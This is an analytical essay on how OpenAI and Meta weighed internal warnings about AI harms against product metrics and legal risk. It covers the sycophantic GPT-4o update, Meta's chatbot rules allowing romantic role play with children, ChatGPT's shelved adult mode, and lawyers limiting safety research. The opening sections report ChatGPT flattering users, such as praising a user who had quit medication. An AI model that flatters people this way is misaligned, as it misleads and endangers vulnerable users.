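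In April 2025 ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. To make an update, the company has the model write answers, scores them, and trains the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The new score probably reduced the influence of the main score, which had held back sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users instead of helping them. Other changes may have contributed, although each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

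OpenAI checked its updates in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned users with bad intentions. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model for hours in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said it "felt" slightly off.
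- An A/B test gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of launch review.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct for The New York Times how OpenAI chose an update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate updates and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one known as HH and were more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it.

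The company and its staff describe the warning differently. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a manager can do little with "it feels off" but can test "it flatters people", for example by sending the model 200 bad business ideas and counting how many it praises.

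OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one that praised a user who reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

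OpenAI reversed its mistake within days, which could be an argument for letting product teams decide, but this fault was unusually easy to see because absurd flattery makes a funny screenshot. The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the company kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI describes that version as having "more balanced responses". The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a version can be more balanced than HH and still be sycophantic.

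### Why the A/B test was poor evidence

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to its testers. But before launch, it was weighing a few people's impressions against data from real users, and many managers would have made the same choice.

The data were weaker than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by counting them. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery would raise its score. The good result showed that training had worked as designed, but not whether the design was good for users.

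Rare harms were also a problem, as they are in any small trial. After releasing a newer model, GPT-5, that August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Suppose a trial gives an update to 10,000 users and compares them with 10,000 others. At that rate, about seven people in the comparison group would show signs. If the update doubled the rate, about 14 people in the other group would. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

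OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could easily run a trial of that size, but it would first have to decide to count signs of psychosis. In early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for distress. One of the first signs of trouble came from users in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

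Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill without it. HH was also public for only a few days, so it can't account for all of them.

OpenAI calls the testers "experienced model designers" and doesn't identify them as policy, legal or user research staff, so the case shows what can happen when human judgement conflicts with the numbers, but not whether specialists would have judged better. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its testers disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. If they complain about most updates, ignoring them in April was a more reasonable mistake.

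### A study that failed to persuade the product team

OpenAI's safety researchers had evidence of a related problem before April. In autumn 2024 they worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

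The researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside for months, until it learned how badly some users had been affected.

The colleagues had a point, since lonely or unwell people may simply use ChatGPT more. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so a company can reasonably require much weaker evidence for it than for withdrawing a product. OpenAI seems to have asked whether the study was good enough in general, when it only had to be good enough to justify this small change.

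The reminder also conflicted with how the company measured success. By April, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and a reminder that sends people away for an hour might well lower it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed itself to several changes in launch review:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch. OpenAI promised to act on qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
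- Launch review would include tests for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The promise about qualitative warnings addresses what went wrong in April, but it is hard to check. The *Tech Brief*, by four former US government technology officials, noted three months later that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The officials also asked who had been accountable for authorising the release, which OpenAI's account attributes only to "we".

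Later models did improve. When Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, they found the newer model better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a further update. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI set those standards and measured the results itself, but the results suggest that outside experts can change a product once the company has decided to fix a problem.

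The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange", with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved a rulebook with passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. The rulebook, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, was more than 200 pages long and set out for staff and contractors which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products.

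Reuters obtained the rulebook and published its findings in August 2025. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* quotes a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

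Meta has not explained how the error happened, and the possible causes need different remedies. Somebody may have added the examples after the reviewers signed off. The reviewers may have approved 200 pages without reading each example, perhaps because every department assumed that another had considered children. Or they may have read the passages and accepted them. The rules limited how chatbots could describe children under 13, so somebody had evidently thought about what to allow.

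The document's purpose may have made it easier to approve. It stated that its rules didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. A reviewer who would never have agreed that a chatbot should flirt with a child may have thought she was only deciding which answers contractors had to reject. But contractors and engineers relied on those decisions. Once the document listed a harmful answer as acceptable, anyone who used it to check a chatbot would pass that answer, however carefully they tested.

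US Senator Markey (2025) asked Meta in a letter how it had produced and approved the document, how examples got into it, and whether the staff who tested the chatbots by trying to make them misbehave had access to it. Meta's answers would help show which explanation is right. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

### The objections of Meta's child safety staff

Other specialists at Meta had objected. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public internal emails and messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them.

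In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters under 18. He didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, who then led global policy, wrote that Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of them, and predicted a public backlash.

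The staff seem to have won part of the argument. In a message from February 2024, an employee reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, believed adults should not have romantic conversations with under-age characters and wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted rules that were "less restrictive than proposed" and based on choice and non-censorship, and he wanted to allow adults racier conversations.

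In March 2024 one employee wrote that the staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

New Mexico argues that Zuckerberg drove Meta to reject its own safety staff's advice. Meta accuses the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and says that even those documents show Zuckerberg ordering limits for minors. Both sides can find support in the messages. Lawyers trying to prove a case select the most damaging emails from a much larger set, and none of those cited is by Zuckerberg, so his views come second-hand. But however selectively the emails were chosen, they show that senior staff objected to this harm in writing at about the time the chatbots launched.

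Getting the chief executive's agreement wasn't enough either. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised under-age characters, more than a year after Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed letting adults use such characters for romance. Either Meta never built a working safeguard based on his view, or the safeguard failed. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's email, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could build a new version.

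It isn't clear whether Sinha or Davis ever reviewed the rulebook. If they didn't, Meta had the right experts and left them out of the approval. If they did, either somebody overruled them or they missed the passages. In either case, approval by "legal" and "public policy" did not mean that everyone in those fields agreed.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

People at OpenAI had argued about sexual chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company's language model powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues agreed with her that Replika's use of the model was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked.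 The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how much Krueger's tests contributed to either outcome.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on mental health, child development and technology. Members had already advised the company informally on parental controls, including the tone of the messages parents receive if their child seems to be in distress. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company promised to keep learning from the council but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

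Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature that December, then in the first quarter of 2026.

When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all its members opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to get access. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it intended to go ahead. Council members had influenced how the company worded its messages to parents, but they had no power to decide whether it launched a product.

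### How many minors would get through

The warning about minors concerned something OpenAI could measure. The company uses a model to estimate whether a user is under 18 from clues such as the age they give, how long they have had the account and the times of day they use it. It does not ask every user for identification. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system treats a user as a minor when the estimate is uncertain, and that adults can correct a mistake by taking a selfie.

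At one point OpenAI's age-classification system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given up to 12 million of them access to erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

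That reply doesn't settle whether 12% was low enough for this feature. The same error rate might be acceptable for a filter that hides violent images and unacceptable for one that controls access to erotica. OpenAI could also choose a stricter setting, which would inconvenience more adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million adult users a week. If a stricter setting cut the error for minors from 12% to 3%, it would keep out another nine million minors. If it also raised the share of adults treated as minors from 10% to 20%, another 80 million adults would have to prove their age. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but choosing a setting means deciding how much inconvenience to adults is justified to protect one more child. A child safety specialist or a lawyer has as much to contribute to that decision as an engineer.

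The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10% across all users. This rate is less useful because it doesn't separate minors who get in from adults who are kept out.

### Why OpenAI postponed it

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month. It said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The council had raised similar concerns, so its warning seems to have worked.

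But the project had other problems too. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they used data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some staff doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI initially said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had played a part.

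Outside analysts disagreed about the main reason for OpenAI's retreat from erotica. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school saw it mainly as a business decision, like OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora the same week, while the company was courting investors.

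OpenAI told the council in January that it would proceed, which suggests that the council's opposition was not enough by itself to stop the feature. The warning may have had more effect once it became public. The Wall Street Journal reported it before OpenAI shelved the feature, and an investor who read that all of the company's own advisers opposed the plan would have had good reason to ask whether it was worth the risk.

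OpenAI also dismissed its vice-president of product policy, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. The company says she discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she calls "absolutely false", according to Futurism. OpenAI says that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised and, according to TechSpot, that she made valuable contributions. It isn't clear from the public record who is right, so the dismissal isn't evidence of how OpenAI treats people who object to a launch.

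### Where things stood in late 2026

By early September 2026, OpenAI had not launched adult mode, cancelled it or set a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT still restricted explicit content for everyone.

For minors, by contrast, OpenAI had tightened its restrictions. In August it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version depends on the same kind of age detection, so a teenager whom the system takes for an adult doesn't get its protections. Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October, found that it failed in five areas and called it an "unacceptable risk" (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

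Lawsuits had meanwhile begun to draw on the warnings. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida filed a similar case. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, and point to whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that it should have known the dangers. These are allegations, and OpenAI, in its account of April 2025, describes the sycophancy as unintended.

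### Which remedy suits which failure

A company that misdiagnoses one of these cases may choose a remedy that does nothing.

| Failure | Remedy | What would not help by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not seen | Reviewers with different knowledge, trials with volunteers, and a search for signs of harm in real use | A veto, because nobody has an objection to raise |
| Harm seen but not provable | A rule, agreed before testing starts, for warnings that conflict with the numbers | Another opinion of the same kind |
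| Harm proved but outweighed | Power to stop the launch, or penalties from outside the company | More evidence |
| Harm approved by the reviewers | A second review by people who had no part in the approval, and publication of the rules | A veto for the same reviewers |

In emails that reached Altman in March 2025, users described the problem before the company had a name for it, which suggests that users' own accounts are a place to look for unseen harm. A user researcher who interviewed 20 of the heaviest users every month might have heard about the problem sooner and could have told the engineers what to count.

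When someone sees a harm but can't prove it, the company needs to know how much a vague warning is worth. Let p be the chance that the warning is right, q the chance that a short investigation would find the fault, H the cost of launching with it, and C the cost of the delay. Delay is worthwhile if:

p × q × H > C

If a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week's work has a 50% chance of finding the fault, the company should wait whenever the warning has more than a 10% chance of being right. Testers who are wrong most of the time could therefore still be worth listening to. A company can estimate the chance that a warning is right by recording each warning and what happened afterwards, including the false alarms. The harm from a bad launch is harder to estimate, because harm to users may never appear in the company's accounts, and a product manager who counts only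 bad publicity will launch too often.

None of the three cases is a pure example of a harm that was proved but outweighed. The dispute over Meta's parental controls comes close, although in early 2024 the staff were predicting harm more than documenting it. Adult mode also comes close, because in January OpenAI intended to launch it against the unanimous advice of its council, but the company then changed its mind. Another study does little to help a specialist whose evidence is accepted but outweighed. A veto would help against a product manager, but if the chief executive makes the decision, as Meta's employees reported, only directors, investors, regulators or courts can make him reconsider. Investors seem to have made OpenAI reconsider adult mode by questioning whether the profit justified the risk.

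A harm that the reviewers approve is the hardest for a company to detect, because its records show that the process worked. Each month, Meta could have shown 30 random examples from its rulebook to child psychologists and parents, without naming the people who had approved them. If 10 of 600 examples were seriously wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 40% of the time, and six monthly samples, without repeating any examples, would include at least one about 97% of the time. Concentrating on the examples that involve children would find the seriously wrong ones much faster.

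## Whether legal review uncovers harms or hides them

A company can only act on harms that someone has looked for, and its lawyers influence who looks and what they write down. The same lawyer may block a discriminatory feature and also persuade a user researcher not to run a study. Both decisions can protect the company from a lawsuit, but dropping the study may leave users worse off.

### How lawyers bring harms to light

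Suppose the ranking assistant's team wants to score video interviews by measuring applicants' faces. The engineers would test whether the scores predict who does well in the job. A lawyer would ask how many applicants live in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before they scan the shape of someone's face. Damages start at $1,000 a person, so scanning 20,000 applicants without consent could cost the company $20 million.

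A figure like that gets a product manager's attention. Ethics staff often struggle to show what a harm will cost the business, while a lawyer can sometimes point to an amount set in the statute. Outside lawsuits have a similar effect. For example, a settlement with the US government required Meta to build its system for evening out who sees housing adverts. A lawyer has less influence where no law covers the harm, as when a chatbot patronises all its users equally.

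Lawyers can also stop a harmful idea before anyone builds it, if people tell them about it. Clients are more likely to do that when the conversation is confidential. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the Superior Court of the District of Columbia explains that a lawyer who hears an illegal plan must urge the client to abandon it. The court quotes a remark attributed to Elihu Root, an American lawyer and statesman, that about half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop".

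### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege is the rule that keeps such conversations out of court. It covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the facts they discuss. For the ranking assistant, it would work roughly like this:

| Item | Can someone suing the company obtain it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer's confidential question to a company lawyer about whether marking down employment gaps is legal | Usually not |
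| The lawyer's answer | Usually not |
| The engineer's test showing that the assistant ranks women lower | Usually, even if the engineer sent the lawyer a copy |
| The lawyer's opinion that customers would find a feature annoying | Often, because this is business advice |
| The lawyer's advice to destroy the test results | Usually, because privilege doesn't cover help with a crime or fraud |

The third row is more complicated if the company has a lawyer commission the test as part of preparing legal advice, because a court may then have to decide whether the results are privileged. The lawyer may also limit who sees the results, since sharing privileged material widely can end the privilege. The engineers who would have to fix the assistant may then get only a summary.

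The fourth row matters because company lawyers often comment on more than the law. In August 2026, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to exclude all testimony by a former Meta researcher about what lawyers had told him. She said she would not uphold a privilege claim where "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She planned to consider each communication separately.

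The attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so a researcher who thinks the public should see a lawyer's message can't waive it.

### When a company is better off not looking

In a hypothetical example, a company is considering a $1 million study of a new feature. The feature has a 20% chance of causing a harm that would cost the company $50 million, and the study would find the harm if it exists. Without the study, the company's expected loss is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million.

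If the company would act on the study's result, its expected loss falls by 80%, from $10 million to $2 million. The study costs $1 million, so the company gains $7 million on average.

If the company would not act on the study's findings, it still expects to lose $10 million. It also faces $30 million in extra liability if the harm exists, because the study proves that the company knew. That liability adds an average of $6 million to the expected loss. Together with the study's $1 million cost, it leaves the company $7 million worse off than if it had not run the study.

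The lawyer may not know in advance what the product team will do. If *a* is the chance that the team would act on a finding, the study's average value in millions of dollars is:

7a − 7(1 − a) = 14a − 7

The study saves more money than it costs only if that chance is above 50%. So a lawyer who has watched a product team ignore the last three warnings could be giving sound financial advice when she recommends against a fourth study. She would have less reason to object if specialists could make the team fix what they found.

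The example leaves out some costs. People hurt before the fix may still sue and cite the study. If the company faced the extra $30 million even after fixing the problem, its average gain would fall from $7 million to $1 million. A $5 million fix would cancel the remaining $1 million, because the company has a 20% chance of needing it.

The next table shows how different rules would change the company's decision.

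| Rule | Value of the study if the company acts | Value if it doesn't act | Chance of acting needed for the study to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about a harm costs $30 million unless the company acts | +$7 million | −$7 million | Above 50% |
| Knowing costs $30 million even if the company acts | +$1 million | −$7 million | Above 87.5% |
| Courts can never use the company's research | +$7 million | −$1 million | Above 12.5% |
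| A company that doesn't look pays the same $30 million as one that knows and doesn't act | +$13 million | −$1 million | Above about 7% |

Keeping all research out of court would encourage companies to look for harms, but would make it cheaper to ignore what they found. Under that rule, a company that acts on its study is $8 million better off on average than one that ignores it, compared with $14 million under the first rule.

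The last rule rewards companies for both looking for harms and fixing them, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a court would have to decide what a careful company should have studied, and companies might respond with cheap studies designed to find nothing. None of the four rules accounts for harm to people who never sue, so a study may be worth doing for everyone else even if it loses the company money.

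### What former Meta researchers told the Senate

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers who had worked on the company's virtual reality products accused it of avoiding knowledge of harms. Theirs is the best documented dispute between user researchers and company lawyers, though the products were not AI models.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified on 9 September to a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to its users, particularly children in virtual reality. Five other current and former Meta researchers had joined him in disclosing information.

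WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports their main allegations:

- Lawyers monitored researchers, and the company had reports edited or destroyed.
- Savage, who specialised in young people's safety, said Meta explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.
- Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence that children in Germany had been solicited.

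The whistleblowers also said Meta had suppressed research on psychological harm to women, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025).

In the *Written Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage complained partly about studies that never took place. She argued that Meta knew enough from social media to identify the likely dangers to children early in its work on virtual reality. She thought it should have studied how much parents knew about what their children did in virtual reality.

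Senators later wrote to Meta about a "Social Issues Protocol", which they said they learned about from documents given to their offices. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) describes the protocol as requiring additional, advance review of research on subjects such as human trafficking. The senators said Meta had "straightjacketed" its staff with the protocol, and they asked for the company's research and policies.

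Extra review can have a legitimate purpose. A researcher who interviews children, for example, needs their parents' permission and has to know whom to tell if a child describes a crime. American privacy law also creates a less benign reason for caution. A company that runs a service for the general public takes on duties towards a child under 13 once it actually knows the child's age. If a researcher writes down that a nine-year-old is using a headset, one lawyer might make sure Meta gets the parents' consent or deletes the child's data, while another might tell the researcher to stop asking about age.

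The same protocol could uncover harms or hide them. As with Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses, outsiders could judge it better if Meta published how many proposals it had changed or refused.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

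The 180 approved studies don't rebut Savage's accusation, because a company can approve that many and still forbid one researcher to ask what is happening to children. The figure also doesn't show how many of the studies were mainly about safety or whether lawyers changed them. But it is hard to reconcile with the broader accusation that the company refused to study young people at all.

The documents given to senators are evidence that the protocol existed, but the order to erase the German evidence is still only an allegation, which Meta denies.

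### What the lawyers' messages show

Court records give firmer evidence of how Meta's lawyers dealt with research, though that research concerned teenagers and social media, not virtual reality. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of breaking consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled on the dispute in October 2025.

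In two of the documents, Meta researchers relayed a lawyer's advice to remove parts of a study showing that the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The lawyer's stated reason was that government investigators could use the research. A third document described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

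Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to "obfuscate its potential liability". She therefore applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District of Columbia, certain other serious misconduct. She said she was not deciding whether Meta had done this. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

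Two California courts then considered the same documents and left them privileged. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) gives the federal court's reasons. "Spoliation" means destroying or altering evidence. The first two documents were about changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but staff kept the original language. The third was about redesigning that study. Staff did edit the slides in the fourth, but Meta still had the earlier versions.

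The federal court ordered Meta to produce those earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see every change. It warned that a basic premise of its ruling would fail if the versions did not exist. In May 2026 a magistrate judge again let Meta withhold lawyers' messages about a slide deck but made it produce the original deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

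In July 2026, the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's decision. It found no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the outcome doesn't mean that the appeals court would have ruled as she did.

Business groups say lawyers do this sort of editing all the time, for good reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that an employee may present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, or write "this is negligence" without knowing what negligence means in law. If courts treated all advice that reduces legal risk as misconduct, employees would stop asking for it.

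Legal review can make a report's wording more accurate. In a hypothetical report, a lawyer might change "our app is ruining teenagers' sleep" to "12% of the teenagers in this survey said they slept worse." But if she also deletes the 12% figure, an executive who reads only the final version won't know about the finding.

The California decisions protect plaintiffs better than they protect the product's users. A plaintiff can find a missing paragraph years later by comparing two versions of a report, but the product manager needed that paragraph before launch.

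Nobody can compare versions of a study that never took place. As quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, the Los Angeles court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. A lawyer can therefore advise a company in confidence not to run a study. If the company follows that advice, it may have hidden nothing from the court, because it never learned what the study would have found.

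### The penalties in New Mexico and the settlement with the states

The New Mexico lawsuit that revealed Meta's messages about romantic chatbots has ended in two awards. The state won $375 million in penalties earlier in 2026, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the money would go to young people's mental health and education about social media, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026).

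The total is $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate of profit, the company earns $942 million in less than six days. A penalty of that size may do little to change what its managers want studied.

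Larger sums followed. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about three and a half months of its 2025 profit, to settle claims by 47 states that its platforms harmed young people (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October New Mexico won $25 billion in a separate case about deceiving Facebook users over privacy, Meta's largest fine so far (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). Because that award concerned privacy rather than child safety, it does not count toward what the research dispute cost Meta.

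Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the August settlement came in the second week of a federal trial involving four of the states. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict. The California Attorney General announced it as a proposal that needed a judge's approval through a consent judgment, which would let the court enforce its terms.

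In the settlement's main terms, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram and to changes designed to reduce young people's use of them. These measures address harms that are already known. A settlement could also help uncover other harms by requiring a company to keep studying young users and to let an outside monitor see which proposals it had turned down.

### Whether lawsuits lead to more research or less

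The states' success could discourage other companies from studying harms. The states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). When the District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, announced the settlement, he said that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", News From The States reported. A lawyer at an AI company could take that as a reason for the company to fix products sooner or to do less research.

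The District's documents are the best evidence of the second response. Federal lawsuits over teenagers and social media had been combined into one case by 6 October 2022, and the earliest of the four documents dates from 12 November, about five weeks later. In one document, the stated reason for blocking or redesigning research is the risk from lawsuits. But the company's opponents chose these four documents, so they can't show how common such advice was, and the federal court found that some of the changes never happened.

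Savage's testimony suggests that outside pressure can also lead companies to investigate harms. She said Meta did not prioritize child safety in research and investment until regulators began to press it. OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, even though people suing it could quote the figure.

Lawsuits may change the kind of research companies do more than the amount. A company under investigation has good reason to test whether its parental controls work, since a favourable result would help its defence. It has less reason to ask children an open question such as "What happened the last time you felt unsafe here?" Companies could therefore run more studies but make fewer unexpected findings.

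Researchers could test this by comparing the studies a company proposed, approved and finished before and after someone sued it. Meta's figure of nearly 180 approvals covers only the years since 2022 and excludes proposals the company refused. The evidence also comes mainly from one social media company, so it is a weak guide to what AI laboratories do.

### Protecting people who look for harms

American lending law already gives banks a narrow incentive to look for discrimination and fix it. If a bank sends Black and white testers with similar finances to ask for loans, it can withhold the results from regulators and from people who sue, but only if it takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation. The protection doesn't cover the bank's ordinary loan files, so a rejected applicant can still use those to prove discrimination.

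In the invented example, a rule like this would move a company from the second row of the table to the first. The study would then be worth running if the chance of acting on it were above 50%, instead of 87.5%. The maker of the ranking assistant might be more willing to test it with paired résumés, because the company could keep the results confidential if it fixed the bias. But applicants whom the assistant had already rejected would lose useful evidence, and someone would have to judge whether the fix was good enough.

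A company can keep every version of a study and log each proposal, who asked for changes and what they changed. This is simpler and needs no new law. The log needn't repeat the lawyer's advice. An executive outside the legal and product teams who reviewed the log every few months could notice, for example, that a user researcher had asked four times to study older applicants and never got permission.

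A company could also separate the lawyers who defend it in court from those who advise on products. A litigator defending a case has a strong reason to see new research as evidence against her client. A product lawyer is better placed to ask what the company will do if a study finds harm, and to get the product manager's answer in writing before the study starts.

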